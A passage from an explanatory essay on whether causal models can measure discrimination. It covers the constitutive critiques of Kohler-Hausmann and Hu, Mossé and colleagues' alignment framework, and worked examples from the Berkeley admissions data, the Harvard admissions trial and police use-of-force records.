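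5. So an audit study does not isolate the effect of race, and no better design could, because there is no isolated effect to find.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the third step with a high-school diploma. Like an arrest record, a diploma can mean different things for Black and white people. Segregation and neglect left Black neighbourhoods in most large American cities with worse schools on average. A researcher could name a mostly white or an integrated school, or add a test score, but each of these also carries racial meaning.

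If a researcher could cancel every assumption an employer might make about a Black applicant, only the employer's reaction to skin colour as a bare physical fact would remain. That reaction would be like a dislike of freckles, which governments do not set up agencies to prevent. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that an experiment that isolated race completely would remove what makes racial discrimination a distinctive wrong.

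On this view, discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*: like cruelty, it both describes an act and evaluates it, so a true counterfactual is not enough to establish it. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert took the example of an Asian American male applicant who was not disadvantaged and had a 25% chance of admission. The expert calculated that the applicant's chance would have been above 36% if Harvard had treated him as white, and above 95% if it had treated him as African American. Someone could accept these figures and still deny that Harvard had wronged him.

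The Harvard case shows that a difference in treatment is not enough for discrimination, but it may still be necessary. If the shopkeeper gave everyone a free newspaper, Murphy would have no complaint. Only the fourth and fifth steps challenge this more modest role for the causal test, and a defender of the test can dispute them. Both applications carry the same diploma, and if an employer thinks less of it when the applicant is Black, that may simply be one way her race affects the decision.

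Kohler-Hausmann does not reject audit studies either, but argues that people recognise the studies' results as discrimination because they already believe that Black and white applicants with the credentials in the study deserve the same response.

### Practices that make up a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the objection to causal diagrams. They begin with religion, since few people think of being Catholic as a bodily trait. Suppose a diagram has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the pope is infallible. An analyst could then intervene so that all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a synagogue instead. Modularity would require everything else about being Catholic to stay the same, but a religion changed in this way would no longer be Catholicism as people know it. An individual Catholic can depart from these practices and beliefs without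 changing what Catholicism is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the imagined example of Clara, who rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six.

They then apply the point to the diagram of admissions at Berkeley, in which an arrow runs from sex to choice of department:

1. The arrow implies that sex and choice of department are distinct, so that either could change while the other kept its meaning and its remaining effects.
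2. Sex, as a social category, partly consists of practices and expectations, including the pattern that more men than women apply to study mathematics.
3. Changing what partly makes up a category changes the category.
4. So no intervention can change one of them and leave the other as it was.
5. So a "direct effect of sex", calculated with department held fixed, is not an effect of sex as it exists in our society.

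The same reasoning applies to race. If names, schools and neighbourhoods are part of what it is to be Black in America, no intervention can change a person's race without also changing those things.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them acts unfairly, but the wrong has nothing to do with anyone's standing in society. If a society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be much more serious. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann infer that any category people can discriminate against, in the sense that concerns the law, must consist of more than a physical trait.

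The example also fits a weaker conclusion. Social practices may give a trait its moral importance without being part of the trait. Someone who thinks race is purely a matter of ancestry can still hold that rejecting people for their ancestry is especially wrong in a country that enslaved their ancestors.

The third and fourth premises are more convincing about whole societies than about single decisions. Pearl's proposed test for Berkeley is to consider what would happen if applicants reported a randomly chosen sex on their forms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such counterfactuals strange, but this one does not require mathematics to lose its association with men, because changing the sex on a few forms would not change the national pattern of applications.

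Their objection is much stronger against Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson's question of how much of the health gap between Black and white Americans would remain if Black families had the same distribution of wealth and neighbourhoods as white families. Kohler-Hausmann asks why anyone would expect race to have the same relationship to health in a society that had changed so much. What it means to be Black would probably have changed too, and the remaining gap with it.

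### Diagrams without causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want modellers to keep drawing causal diagrams, and they admire Pearl for making researchers state their assumptions. They also want a further kind of diagram that shows what a category consists of. A constitutive diagram of sex might link expectations about careers, clothing and fields of study to show how together they give the category its meaning. Its lines would not represent causes, so an analyst could not use them to calculate direct and indirect effects. The diagram would instead help answer questions such as what it would mean to be a woman in a society where mathematics was no longer associated with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the purpose of anti-discrimination law is to bring about changes of that kind.

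They leave open how to decide which features belong in such a diagram. Two people who disagree about whether attending a women's college is part of being a woman could each draw a diagram that matched their view, and the diagrams would not show who was right.

Hu has applied the constitutive view to algorithms. A lender's algorithm may use an applicant's postcode, which is correlated with race, even if it never receives her race. A classic example of using postcodes this way is redlining, in which lenders used them to deny financial services to Black applicants (Phenomenal World 2019). In other cases it is less clear when a decision based on a correlate of race is based on race. The usual approach is to identify the causal effects of race and then distinguish among them. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that this approach fails and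 that a constructivist theory of race gives a principled answer. On this theory, some correlations make race the social position that it is, and acting on those correlations is acting on the basis of race.

In a segregated city, where people live may well be part of what their race is socially. If so, a lender who relies on postcodes is deciding on the basis of race, whatever the lender intends and whether or not the data includes race. By contrast, if Black applicants happened to apply more often on Tuesdays one month, an algorithm that marked down Tuesday applications would harm them, but it would not be deciding on the basis of race, because the correlation is accidental and the day people apply is not part of their race.

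Income is a harder case. If economic disadvantage is part of the social position of Black Americans, a lender who checks applicants' incomes is also deciding on the basis of race. Yet few people would want to forbid lenders from checking income. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply, as they do in their earlier paper about sex, that not every practice that acts on the category is wrongful and that a moral theory has to identify the ones that are. But then the constructivist account does less to settle disputes about algorithms than it first seems to. It can establish that the lender acted on race, but people could still disagree about whether the lender did anything wrong.

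### Race in a model of its own

Mossé and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that names and schools partly constitute race. The August 2025 version of their reply focuses on race, and a later version focuses on gender. In the later version, they point out that constitution causes trouble only if a category and its constituents appear in the same model. A résumé experiment seems to require such a model, because the researcher changes the name, holds the university fixed and draws a conclusion about gender. They argue that replacing gender with the perception of gender does not help, because perceptions of gender are just as entangled with perceptions of names and education. They solve the problem by using two models at different levels of detail.

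Mossé and colleagues give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model has an arrow from an object's exact shade to pecking, and the other has an arrow from its broad colour to pecking. They connect the models with an *alignment*, a function τ that maps values in the detailed model to values in the simple one. For example, τ maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Nobody can change the broad colour without changing the shade, but this no longer matters because neither model contains both.

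The alignment also has to get the effects right. Suppose an experimenter repaints a crimson object cyan and the bird stops pecking. Describing that result in broad terms should give the same answer as changing red to blue in the simple model. If this holds for every intervention I, the alignment is *causally consistent*:

τ(P_low after I) = P_high after τ(I)

P_low and P_high are the probabilities in the detailed and simple models, respectively. A bird that pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet would break the condition, because changing crimson to cyan would stop the pecking while changing scarlet to cyan would make no difference, so "the effect of changing red to blue" would have no single value.

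Mossé and colleagues apply the same method to race:

1. The detailed model contains an applicant's many features, such as appearance, family history, name, education and work, and shows how they affect callbacks.
2. A theory of what constitutes race supplies an alignment from those features to race, ignoring irrelevant ones.
3. The simple model contains race and callbacks. To change someone's race in it means to change her detailed features in some way that the alignment counts as a change of race.
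4. Another alignment keeps only the features on the résumé. It loses nothing that matters to the callback if the employer sees only the résumé.
5. Changing the name on a résumé changes which people could have sent it, and so changes the race most common among them.

If both alignments are causally consistent, the résumé experiment measures an effect of race itself:

P(callback | do(Race 1)) − P(callback | do(Race 2)) = P(callback | do(Résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(Résumé 2))

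Kohler-Hausmann raised another difficulty for theories that divide race into parts: changing one part might alter how the whole works. An experimenter who flooded a city with applications from people called Jamal might change how common recruiters think the name is among Black people. Mossé and colleagues answer that an alignment can depend on how features are distributed, and that an ordinary audit is too small to disturb the distribution much. They acknowledge that sweeping changes, such as new policies, are different. VanderWeele and Robinson's question about wealth and neighbourhoods would involve a change of this kind.

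The 2025 version also gives a causal reading of the question that constitutive diagrams raise. Suppose a girl called Oona may not watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether her parents would let her watch if she were an adult, or whether they would let her watch if childhood were different, so that parents did not supervise what children see. The first comparison changes Oona's features, and the second changes the alignment itself, so that different features make up childhood. Mossé and colleagues likewise distinguish discrimination that would disappear if the person's race were different from discrimination that would disappear if race were constituted differently, and they treat both as causal. An analyst who uses the second definition has to choose an alternative set of norms for comparison, and Mossé and colleagues call the alternative alignment "ideal".

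Separate models answer the formal objection by showing that a causal model can represent a category that partly consists of names and schools. But this answer explains what the résumé experiment means only if causal consistency holds at least approximately, and Mossé and colleagues say that this remains an open question. Unlike the bird, which was trained to treat all shades of red alike, employers may respond differently to different signs of race.

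### Two changes that both count as a change of race

Suppose an employer calls back 20% of applicants named Greg who attended Harvard. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowers the rate to 17%. Keeping the name Greg but changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university in Washington, lowers it to 12%. The figures are invented, but Mossé and colleagues use the same pair of changes. Each change makes it more likely that the applicant is Black, and under the alignment both count as a change of race, even though one lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points and the other by 8.

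The simple model has room for only one effect of race, so the analyst has to combine the two numbers. If w is the weight on the change of name, then:

Effect of race = 3w + 8(1 − w)

| How the analyst combines the two changes | Effect of race |
|---|---|
| Average, with nine-tenths of the weight on the name | 3.5 points |
| Geometric mean, √(3 × 8) | 4.9 points |
| Average, with equal weights | 5.5 points |
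| Larger of the two | 8 points |

Facts can help with the choice. If the employer receives nine applications like Jamal's from Harvard for every one like Greg's from Howard, the first row describes the average loss among these applicants. But facts about the applicants don't settle whether to report an average. Mossé and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that an account of sex discrimination should attend to Black women. An average over all women can hide their experience. Someone persuaded by Crenshaw might report the larger loss.

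The analyst also has to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate. With equal weights, the simple model predicts a callback rate of 14.5% for Black applicants, which is 2.5 points too low for Jamal from Harvard and 2.5 points too high for Greg from Howard. The alignment passes if the analyst allows errors of up to 3 points and fails if the limit is 2. With nine-tenths of the weight on the name, the errors are 0.5 and 4.5 points. An analyst could prefer equal weights because they minimize the larger error, but that means giving the rare résumé as much importance as the common one.

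An employer might object that Harvard is more prestigious than Howard. Suppose that Greg's callback rate would be 14% with a degree from a mostly white university of the same rank as Howard. Then 6 of the 8 points would come from the difference in rank, and only 2 from Howard being historically Black. The equal-weights figure would fall from 5.5 points to 2.5. A constructivist could reply that the ranking of universities is a product of racial history and belongs in the comparison. More data on callbacks would make each of these numbers more precise but wouldn't settle which of them is the effect of race.

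### Thick and thin accounts of race

The seriousness of the modularity problem depends on what race is, and social constructionists disagree about that. *Thin* constructionists hold that society made racial categories important and shaped the lives of the people in them, but that only ancestry and appearance determine who belongs to which category. *Thick* constructionists hold that social facts also help determine a person's race. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes a person's position in the patterns of employment, insurance and housing that go with ancestry and appearance. Others reject social construction altogether, because they either identify races with genetic clusters of human populations or think races do not exist.

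| View | What makes someone Black | Can one causal diagram contain both race and schooling? |
|---|---|---|
| Thin constructionism | Ancestry and appearance | Yes, schooling can be an effect of race |
| Thick constructionism | Ancestry and appearance together with social position | Not if schooling is part of race |
| Races as genetic clusters | Membership of a particular population | Yes |
| Scepticism about race | Nothing | Not race, but perhaps being treated as Black |

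Thick constructionism seems to imply that people could change their race by moving house or choosing a different college. Mossé and colleagues give three answers. First, thin views don't easily account for people who pass as members of another race, or whose race changes when they move to another country. Second, changing a single feature need not change a person's race. Third, a white student who attends a historically Black university does something with racial meaning, so attending one is arguably part of what constitutes race. The third answer is the weakest, because an act can have racial meaning without helping to determine the race of the person who does it.

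Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, suggests that a thick constructionist can keep an ordinary causal comparison. On this account, a racial category consists of membership and the traits that tend to go with it, but actual or presumed descent determines membership. Leavitt imagines a prosecutor's files on a Black man and a white man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The white man is untypical but still white, so a researcher can vary race and neighbourhood separately in the files, and the comparison is well defined. However, if the researcher holds neighbourhood and everything else fixed, the comparison gives only the effect of membership, without the social content that thick constructionists regard as part of race.

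Leavitt's solution works only if descent determines a person's race. Charles Mills, whom Mossé and colleagues count among the thick constructionists, lists culture, experience and self-identification as criteria alongside ancestry. When these criteria conflict, it may be unclear whether the researcher has changed the man's race or only one of the factors that help determine it.

People who reject both thick and thin constructionism face no modularity problem about race, but Mossé and colleagues think their framework is still useful to them. An analyst may count worse treatment because of appearance, ancestry and a few other features as racial discrimination, and want one overall measure of it. This requires a rule for combining the separate effects, which raises the same questions of weighting and consistency. The combined variable could represent *racialisation*, the process by which a society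 treats people as belonging to races, rather than race itself. Someone who thinks that races do not exist can still agree that employers treat people as if they belonged to races.

Rejecting social construction for race leaves the problem in place for other characteristics. Mossé and colleagues note that one would have to reject it for every characteristic the law might protect. It is hard to believe that religion is not socially constructed, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of Catholicism shows.

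### Which features change with the category

In Mossé and colleagues' framework, any feature that an auditor varies as part of a change in gender must be a constituent of gender, but the auditor may hold other constituents fixed. Even a complete theory of gender would therefore not tell the auditor which constituents to vary.

Their example is a variant of the interview in identical dresses, with both the man and the woman in skirts. If one model covers everything, holding clothing fixed implies that clothing is not part of gender, which is an odd assumption for an auditor who cares about gendered rules of dress. With two models, the auditor can treat skirts as part of gender and still put both applicants in them, to compare men who break the rules of dress with women who follow them. Another auditor could agree completely about what gender is but give the man a suit, to compare men and women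 who both dress as employers expect. The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice over sexual orientation in *Bostock v. Clayton County*.

Résumé experiments involve the same choice, though it is easier to overlook. If an auditor changes only "Andrew" to "Anne" on an engineer's résumé, the new résumé may describe far fewer real people than the old one. Mossé and colleagues say that the comparison can still matter if women who study engineering ought to have the same opportunities as men who do. But an auditor who finds no gap and concludes that the employer does not discriminate also assumes that no other comparison matters, such as one between men and women with the educations typical of each group.

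Surveys can show how many men wear skirts to interviews, and an audit can show how employers respond to them, but neither can show whether a man in a skirt is entitled to the response a woman in a skirt would get. Kohler-Hausmann suggests how someone might argue that he is, on the grounds that sex would become less able to produce oppression and inequality if workplaces stopped expecting men and women to dress differently. Evidence could count for or against this prediction, but an employer who accepted it could still say that reducing inequality is not the purpose of a job interview.

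## Choosing what to hold fixed when measuring discrimination

An auditor holds something fixed by writing it on both résumés. In most lawsuits and official inquiries, analysts have to work from records instead, such as a company's hiring files or a police department's reports. They hold something fixed by *controlling* for it, which means comparing people who are alike in that respect and then averaging the comparisons. Opposing experts may accept the same records and statistical methods but control for different things, so that one finds a large disparity and the other finds none.

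Pearl's definition of the direct effect seems to provide a rule for choosing the controls. The person's race or sex changes, while every mediator keeps the value it would have had without that change. The chapter *Mediation* in Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018) applies this rule to pay. A company that paid women less discriminated if the gap was a direct response to their sex, but not if it arose through a mediator such as qualifications, "over which the employer has no control". The reason for holding qualifications fixed is therefore that the employer isn't responsible for them. This leaves open whether to hold fixed a mediator that the employer does control.

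### An interviewer's rating of "fit"

In the hiring example, the direct effect of group was 10 percentage points with referrals held fixed. Suppose the company's files turn out to contain one more item. Interviewers rated each applicant's "fit" with the company as high or low, and managers then looked only at the rating and the referral:

| | With a referral | Without a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants with a high rating | 75% | 75% |
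| Group B applicants with a high rating | 50% | 25% |
| Hiring rate with a high rating | 60% | 25% |
| Hiring rate with a low rating | 20% | 5% |

These figures reproduce the original hiring rates exactly:

Group A with a referral: 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

Group B with a referral: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.40

Group A without a referral: 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20

Group B without a referral: 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.10

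But if the analyst holds the rating fixed as well as the referral, the direct effect falls from 10 points to 0, although the company hired the same people. In each group, managers hired 60% of referred applicants with a high rating, and the groups' hiring rates also match for the other three combinations of referral and rating.

The trade certificate in the earlier example had the same effect on the arithmetic. But applicants already have the certificate when they apply, whereas the company's own interviewers produce the rating. If interviewers marked down group B out of prejudice, controlling for the rating would hide the discrimination.

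In a 2020 essay in Phenomenal World, Lily Hu bases a general objection on this problem. One diagram might have a single arrow from race to wages, while another adds a mediator between them, the part of a segregated labour market in which a person works. People could agree completely about how segregation lowers Black workers' wages and still draw different diagrams, because some regard segregation as part of how race works and others regard it as something separate. The direct effect of race is smaller in the second diagram, and adding more mediators can reduce it to zero.

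Hu considers two ways of defining discrimination as a direct effect. On a negative definition, it is whatever remains after the analyst removes the indirect effects, so it depends on which mediators the analyst drew. On a positive definition, it is a particular mechanism, usually racial animus. This definition does not depend on the diagram, but the analyst can treat the remainder as a measure of animus only by assuming that nothing else could have caused it. People see animus in a gap between the names Greg and Jamal, but not in one between Katie and Claire, because of what they already know about race.

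The objection shows that "the direct effect of race" has no definite size until someone lists the mediators to hold fixed, but not that anything is unclear once the list is complete. The figure for the company is 10 with only referrals held fixed and 0 with ratings held fixed as well, and both figures are correct.

Further evidence can show what the rating contains. Suppose the company recorded its interviews, and a panel rates the transcripts without knowing which group anyone belongs to. The panel gives a high rating to 75% of group A, as the interviewers did, but also to 62.5% of group B's referred applicants and 50% of its unreferred ones. If managers used these ratings as before, they would hire 45% of the referred applicants from group B and 15% of the unreferred ones:

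With a referral: 0.625 × 0.60 + 0.375 × 0.20 = 0.45

Without a referral: 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.15

The gap would shrink from 10 points to 5. Half of it therefore came from interviewers marking down applicants whose answers were rated higher by a panel that did not know their group. The other half came from the answers themselves. If the interviewers asked how applicants would handle an angry customer, the company has a good defence of those 5 points, but if they asked about skiing holidays, the applicants can argue that the company should not have rated the answers at all. The panel's ratings cannot settle that argument, because it is about what an employer may fairly ask for.

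### Berkeley's departments

In Berkeley's graduate admissions for the autumn of 1973, the disputed control was the applicant's choice of department. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, writing in *Science* in 1975, analysed 12,763 applications. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. The figures for six of the largest majors, which DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reproduces from a statistics textbook, look quite different:

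| Major | All applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

The university admitted women at a higher rate than men in four of the six majors. Across all six, though, it admitted about 44% of the men and 30% of the women, the 14-point gap that Plečko and Bareinboim report. About half the men but only 7% of the women had applied to majors A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

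An analyst who holds the choice of major fixed has to average the six comparisons, and the result depends on how much weight each major gets. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each major by its total number of applicants. The same table also allows two other averages, using only the women's choices or only the men's:

| Weights | Admission rate for men | Admission rate for women |
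|---|---|---|
| All applicants' choices | 39% | 43% |
| Women's choices | 30% | 30% |
| Men's choices | 45% | 51% |

Each row is a direct effect in the sense that it holds the major fixed. The middle row shows that little would have changed if the departments had treated the women who actually applied as they treated men. Almost all of the women's advantage in the other rows comes from major A, where only 108 women applied.

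Bickel and colleagues looked at all the departments and found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that the overall gap came from earlier screening. School and upbringing had steered women away from mathematics, and the departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to enter.

The World Economics Association's *Simpson's Paradox* explains why the choice of department is not a confounder in the Berkeley case, though some accounts describe it as a nuisance to remove. Gender affects which department people choose, so controlling for department removes part of gender's influence on admission. The 9-point gap across the whole university was real, because women who applied were less likely than men to get in.

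Choice of major may also be a collider, as referral was in the hiring example. If only exceptionally able women applied to major A, an admission rate of 82% could hide discrimination against them. The table alone can't show whether this happened, but test scores and undergraduate grades could help.

Suppose the committees did treat equally able men and women alike. Whether to hold department fixed then depends on whom the complaint is against. A history department did not decide how many girls learned calculus, so a complaint against its admissions committee should be judged by comparing men and women who applied to history. But if a university decides how many places to fund in each department, it might fund few in the fields that attract women and many in those that attract men. Holding department fixed would then treat the resulting gap in admission rates as the applicants' doing.

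The university could reply that it funds more places where the country needs more graduates, and that it should not be held responsible for what schools did ten years earlier. Its critics could accept every figure in the table and still think that a public university should do something about the pattern. Bickel and colleagues' calculation accounts for the fact that departments made their own decisions, so it is a good test of the committees, but it does not test how the university distributed its places.

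### Harvard's personal rating

Students for Fair Admissions, an organisation opposed to the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging among other things that it penalised Asian American applicants. The disputed variable was the personal rating, a score that admissions staff gave every applicant for traits such as kindness, courage and leadership. Staff also rated applicants' academic, extracurricular and athletic qualities. On average, Asian American applicants received higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

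The economist Peter Arcidiacono, testifying for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model. David Card, testifying for Harvard, put it in. They differed in other ways too:

| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants of special interest to the dean | Left out | Included |
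| Admissions years | Combined | Modelled separately |
| Estimated effect of being Asian American instead of white | About 1 percentage point lower chance of admission | Less than 0.1 point, not statistically significant |

One percentage point is a large effect when only about one applicant in twenty gets in. In a later article with two colleagues, Arcidiacono calculated that Harvard's admission rate for Asian Americans would have been 19% higher without the penalty. Adding the personal rating to that model reduced the penalty by less than half, so the rating does not explain all of the experts' disagreement. Card's model shows a statistically significant penalty if the rating is left out, but a smaller one than Arcidiacono's.

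If being Asian American lowered an applicant's personal rating, controlling for the rating would hide part of the penalty. But staff also read essays and letters that the economists' data captured poorly. If those contained real differences between applicants, leaving the rating out would make the differences look like a penalty. If the rating reflected both a penalty and real differences, neither model would be quite right, just as neither 10 nor 0 would be right for the interviewers if half of the gap in "fit" came from their bias.

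Alumni who interviewed applicants rated the personal qualities of Asian American and white applicants much more similarly than the admissions staff did. The plaintiffs took this as a sign of bias among the staff, most of whom never met the applicants. Harvard pointed out that the staff had read letters from teachers and school counsellors, which the alumni had not seen.

The trial court ruled in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans. The judge considered models with and without the personal rating. She acknowledged that nobody had fully explained the gap in these ratings, but thought that teachers' and counsellors' letters might account for part of it. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020 and found no error in her reliance on models that included the rating.

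In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs on the broader ground that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful, without deciding which economist was right about the personal rating. The majority cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure came from a different comparison, between Harvard's actual admissions and admissions that took no account of race. Harvard's preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants could reduce the number of Asian Americans admitted even if it treated Asian American and white applicants identically.

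The judge's suggestion about letters raises a problem that better data on the rating would not solve. If teachers wrote less warmly about Asian American students than about equally kind white students, the Asian American applicants would lose places because of their race, even if Harvard's staff summarised the letters without adding any bias of their own. Someone who thinks Harvard must answer only for its own staff would hold the letters fixed, but someone who thinks a university shouldn't rely on evidence it has reason to distrust would not. The second person would want a figure closer to Arcidiacono's even after learning that the staff had added no bias.

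### Force after a police stop

Analysts who use police records may hold fixed whether a person was stopped without choosing to, because the police write reports only about people they stop. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2016) examined about five million stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. Black and Hispanic people who were stopped were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some force, from an officer's hands to a baton. After Fryer controlled for 125 variables, including the place, the year and the civilian's behaviour, the odds of force were still 17.8% higher for Black people than for white people.

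The pattern was different for police shootings. In data from Houston, officers were 27.4% less likely to shoot at Black people than at people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, after similar controls, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no difference.

Some of Fryer's controls resemble the rating of "fit", because the officers who used force also described how the civilian behaved. Fryer acknowledges that officers may have had reasons to distort the truth, and cites a case in Cincinnati where an officer's account of a fatal shooting did not match the body camera footage. Fryer says that leaving these controls out does not change the basic findings. Racial differences in non-lethal force also remained large among people whom officers described as fully compliant, did not arrest, and did not find with weapons or contraband.

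Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, raise a problem that would remain even if every report were accurate. If officers stop Black people for things they would overlook in white people, the recorded stops of the two groups are not alike. Suppose officers come across equal numbers of Black and white people in the same circumstances. In serious situations they stop everyone, and in minor ones they stop only Black people:

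| | Serious situations | Minor situations | All recorded stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops of Black people | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Stops in which officers used force | 30 | 10 | 40 (20%) |
| Stops of white people | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stops in which officers used force | 25 | 0 | 25 (25%) |

The records seem to show that officers are rougher with white people. Yet if the 200 Black people had been white, officers would have used force 25 times in the serious situations and never in the minor ones, because they would not have stopped anyone there. So 15 of the 40 uses of force happened because of race. Knox and colleagues derive a formula that recovers this number. Let ρ be the share of Black stops that would not have happened if the person had been white, which is 0.5 here:

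Effect per Black stop = (rate for Black stops − rate for white stops) + ρ × rate for white stops

= (0.20 − 0.25) + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075

Over 200 stops, that comes to 15. Adding more controls to the original comparison would not be enough, because the missing white people are not in the data.

To apply the formula to New York, Knox and colleagues took ρ from earlier research on the same police department. One study implied that 32% of stops of Black people were discriminatory in this sense, and another implied at least 34%. Officers had used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual method would attribute about 10% of these cases to race, but the corrected estimate is 39%. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report in *Corrigendum* that a coding error led them to use 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some calculations for Black people. Fixing the error changes those figures slightly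 but does not change the conclusions.

The correction assumes that officers report all force, never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black person go, and are at least as likely to use force in serious situations as in minor ones. It also assumes that, once the analyst accounts for the recorded circumstances, race is unrelated to anything else about the encounter that affects stops or force.

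*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) tests how much depends on the last of these. Officers who are quick to use force may also spend more time on streets where more Black and Hispanic people live. The records would then show a racial gap even if each officer treated everyone alike. Leavitt and colleagues studied stops of men aged 17 to 26 in New York and compared encounters that matched on place, time and other recorded circumstances. They assumed that in at least 34% of the encounters, officers would stop the man only if he was Black or Hispanic.

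On that assumption, the evidence of discrimination in the use of force remained statistically significant only while the odds of meeting a Black or Hispanic person differed between matched encounters by a factor of less than 1.33. A chance of 50% in one encounter and 57% in another would reach that limit. About 77% of the encounters took place in areas mixed enough to allow differences of roughly this size. Leavitt and colleagues stress that this does not show that officers are fair, since most of the values that remain possible still indicate discrimination. Knox and colleagues' criticism of the usual method therefore seems sound, but the figure of 39% is much less certain.

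Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that records shaped by earlier discrimination can still answer a narrower question. They apply Greiner and Rubin's point about timing to the decision to charge someone after an arrest. The prosecutor perceives the person's race only when the file arrives, so studying only arrested people does not distort an estimate of how race affects the prosecutor's decision. The analyst needs comparable files on Black and white people, and data on everything that influences the prosecutor and differs between the two groups.

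Gaebler and colleagues applied this method to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other features of the case, the charging rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question this result.

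Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to force, because the same officer usually makes the stop and uses the force, and it is difficult to imagine that officer's perception of race changing in between. In the invented figures, their approach would compare only the serious situations, since no white people were stopped in minor ones. Officers used force in 30% of the serious stops of Black people and 25% of the serious stops of white people. If officers had been made to stop white people in minor situations too, and had used force in 10% of those stops, the effect of race after the stop would account for only 5 of the 40 uses of force. The other 10 in Knox and colleagues' total of 15 come from stops that would not have happened to a white person.

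Critics object to the narrower figure for different reasons. Knox and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate it from police records, because an officer's unrecorded sense of threat may affect both the stop and the use of force. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) treats it as the wrong quantity for studying force, since it ignores discrimination in the decision to stop someone. In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020), Zhao, Keele and colleagues warn that an effect among people the police have already detained can differ greatly from more familiar causal effects. They prefer to compare the overall risks that minority and white people face.

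Better data could resolve much of this. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record every passing car, whether or not the police stop it, and linking the number plates to police files. That would show how many white drivers the police let go, but not whether the 10 uses of force in minor situations were racially discriminatory. An officer might say that the stop was wrong but that, once it had begun, anyone who resisted would have met the same force. That excuse is weak if the same officer made the stop, but better if the officer arrived later in response to a colleague's call for help.

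Knox and colleagues also hold something fixed, namely the place and time of an encounter, so their comparison leaves out any decision to send more officers to Black neighbourhoods. They acknowledge this limit and note that such a decision could make policing racially biased even if officers treated everyone they met alike. A complaint against a police chief who made that decision would need a different comparison from a complaint against an officer on patrol.

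### Stating the target before choosing the controls

Defenders of causal methods can answer the problem of inserted mediators by asking analysts to state a *target quantity*, the exact comparison they want to estimate. The target determines which variables to control for. An analyst should control for the rating of "fit" if she wants to know what managers did with the information in front of them, but not if she wants to know how the company's whole process treated applicants with the same referral status. On this view, 10 and 0 are answers to different questions, and adding the rating to the diagram does not show that 10 was wrong.

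Gaebler and colleagues simulated a population in which officers discriminated when making arrests and were also more likely to report Black people as taking part in a drug deal, whatever those people were doing. Prosecutors then relied on these reports and also discriminated themselves. Controlling for everything the prosecutors saw, including the biased reports, gave a correct measure of the prosecutors' own discrimination, while leaving the reports out underestimated it. A variable produced by discrimination can therefore be the right control, depending on what the analysis is meant to measure.

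Leavitt and colleagues separate choosing what to estimate from estimating it. They imagine two experiments with officers who patrol the stairwells of apartment buildings. In the first, a coin toss sends each officer either to a building on the wealthy Upper East Side, where a white person is waiting, or to one in Brownsville, where a Black or Hispanic person is waiting. In the second, each officer has a fixed stairwell, and the coin toss determines who is waiting there. The first experiment lets neighbourhood change along with race, while the second holds it fixed. Without a fair coin, both would face the same two difficulties, because officers might differ in whom they are likely to meet and the records would omit people they did not stop. An analyst can work on those difficulties without settling which experiment matters more. Leavitt and colleagues call that choice substantive and often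 normative, and don't try to make it.

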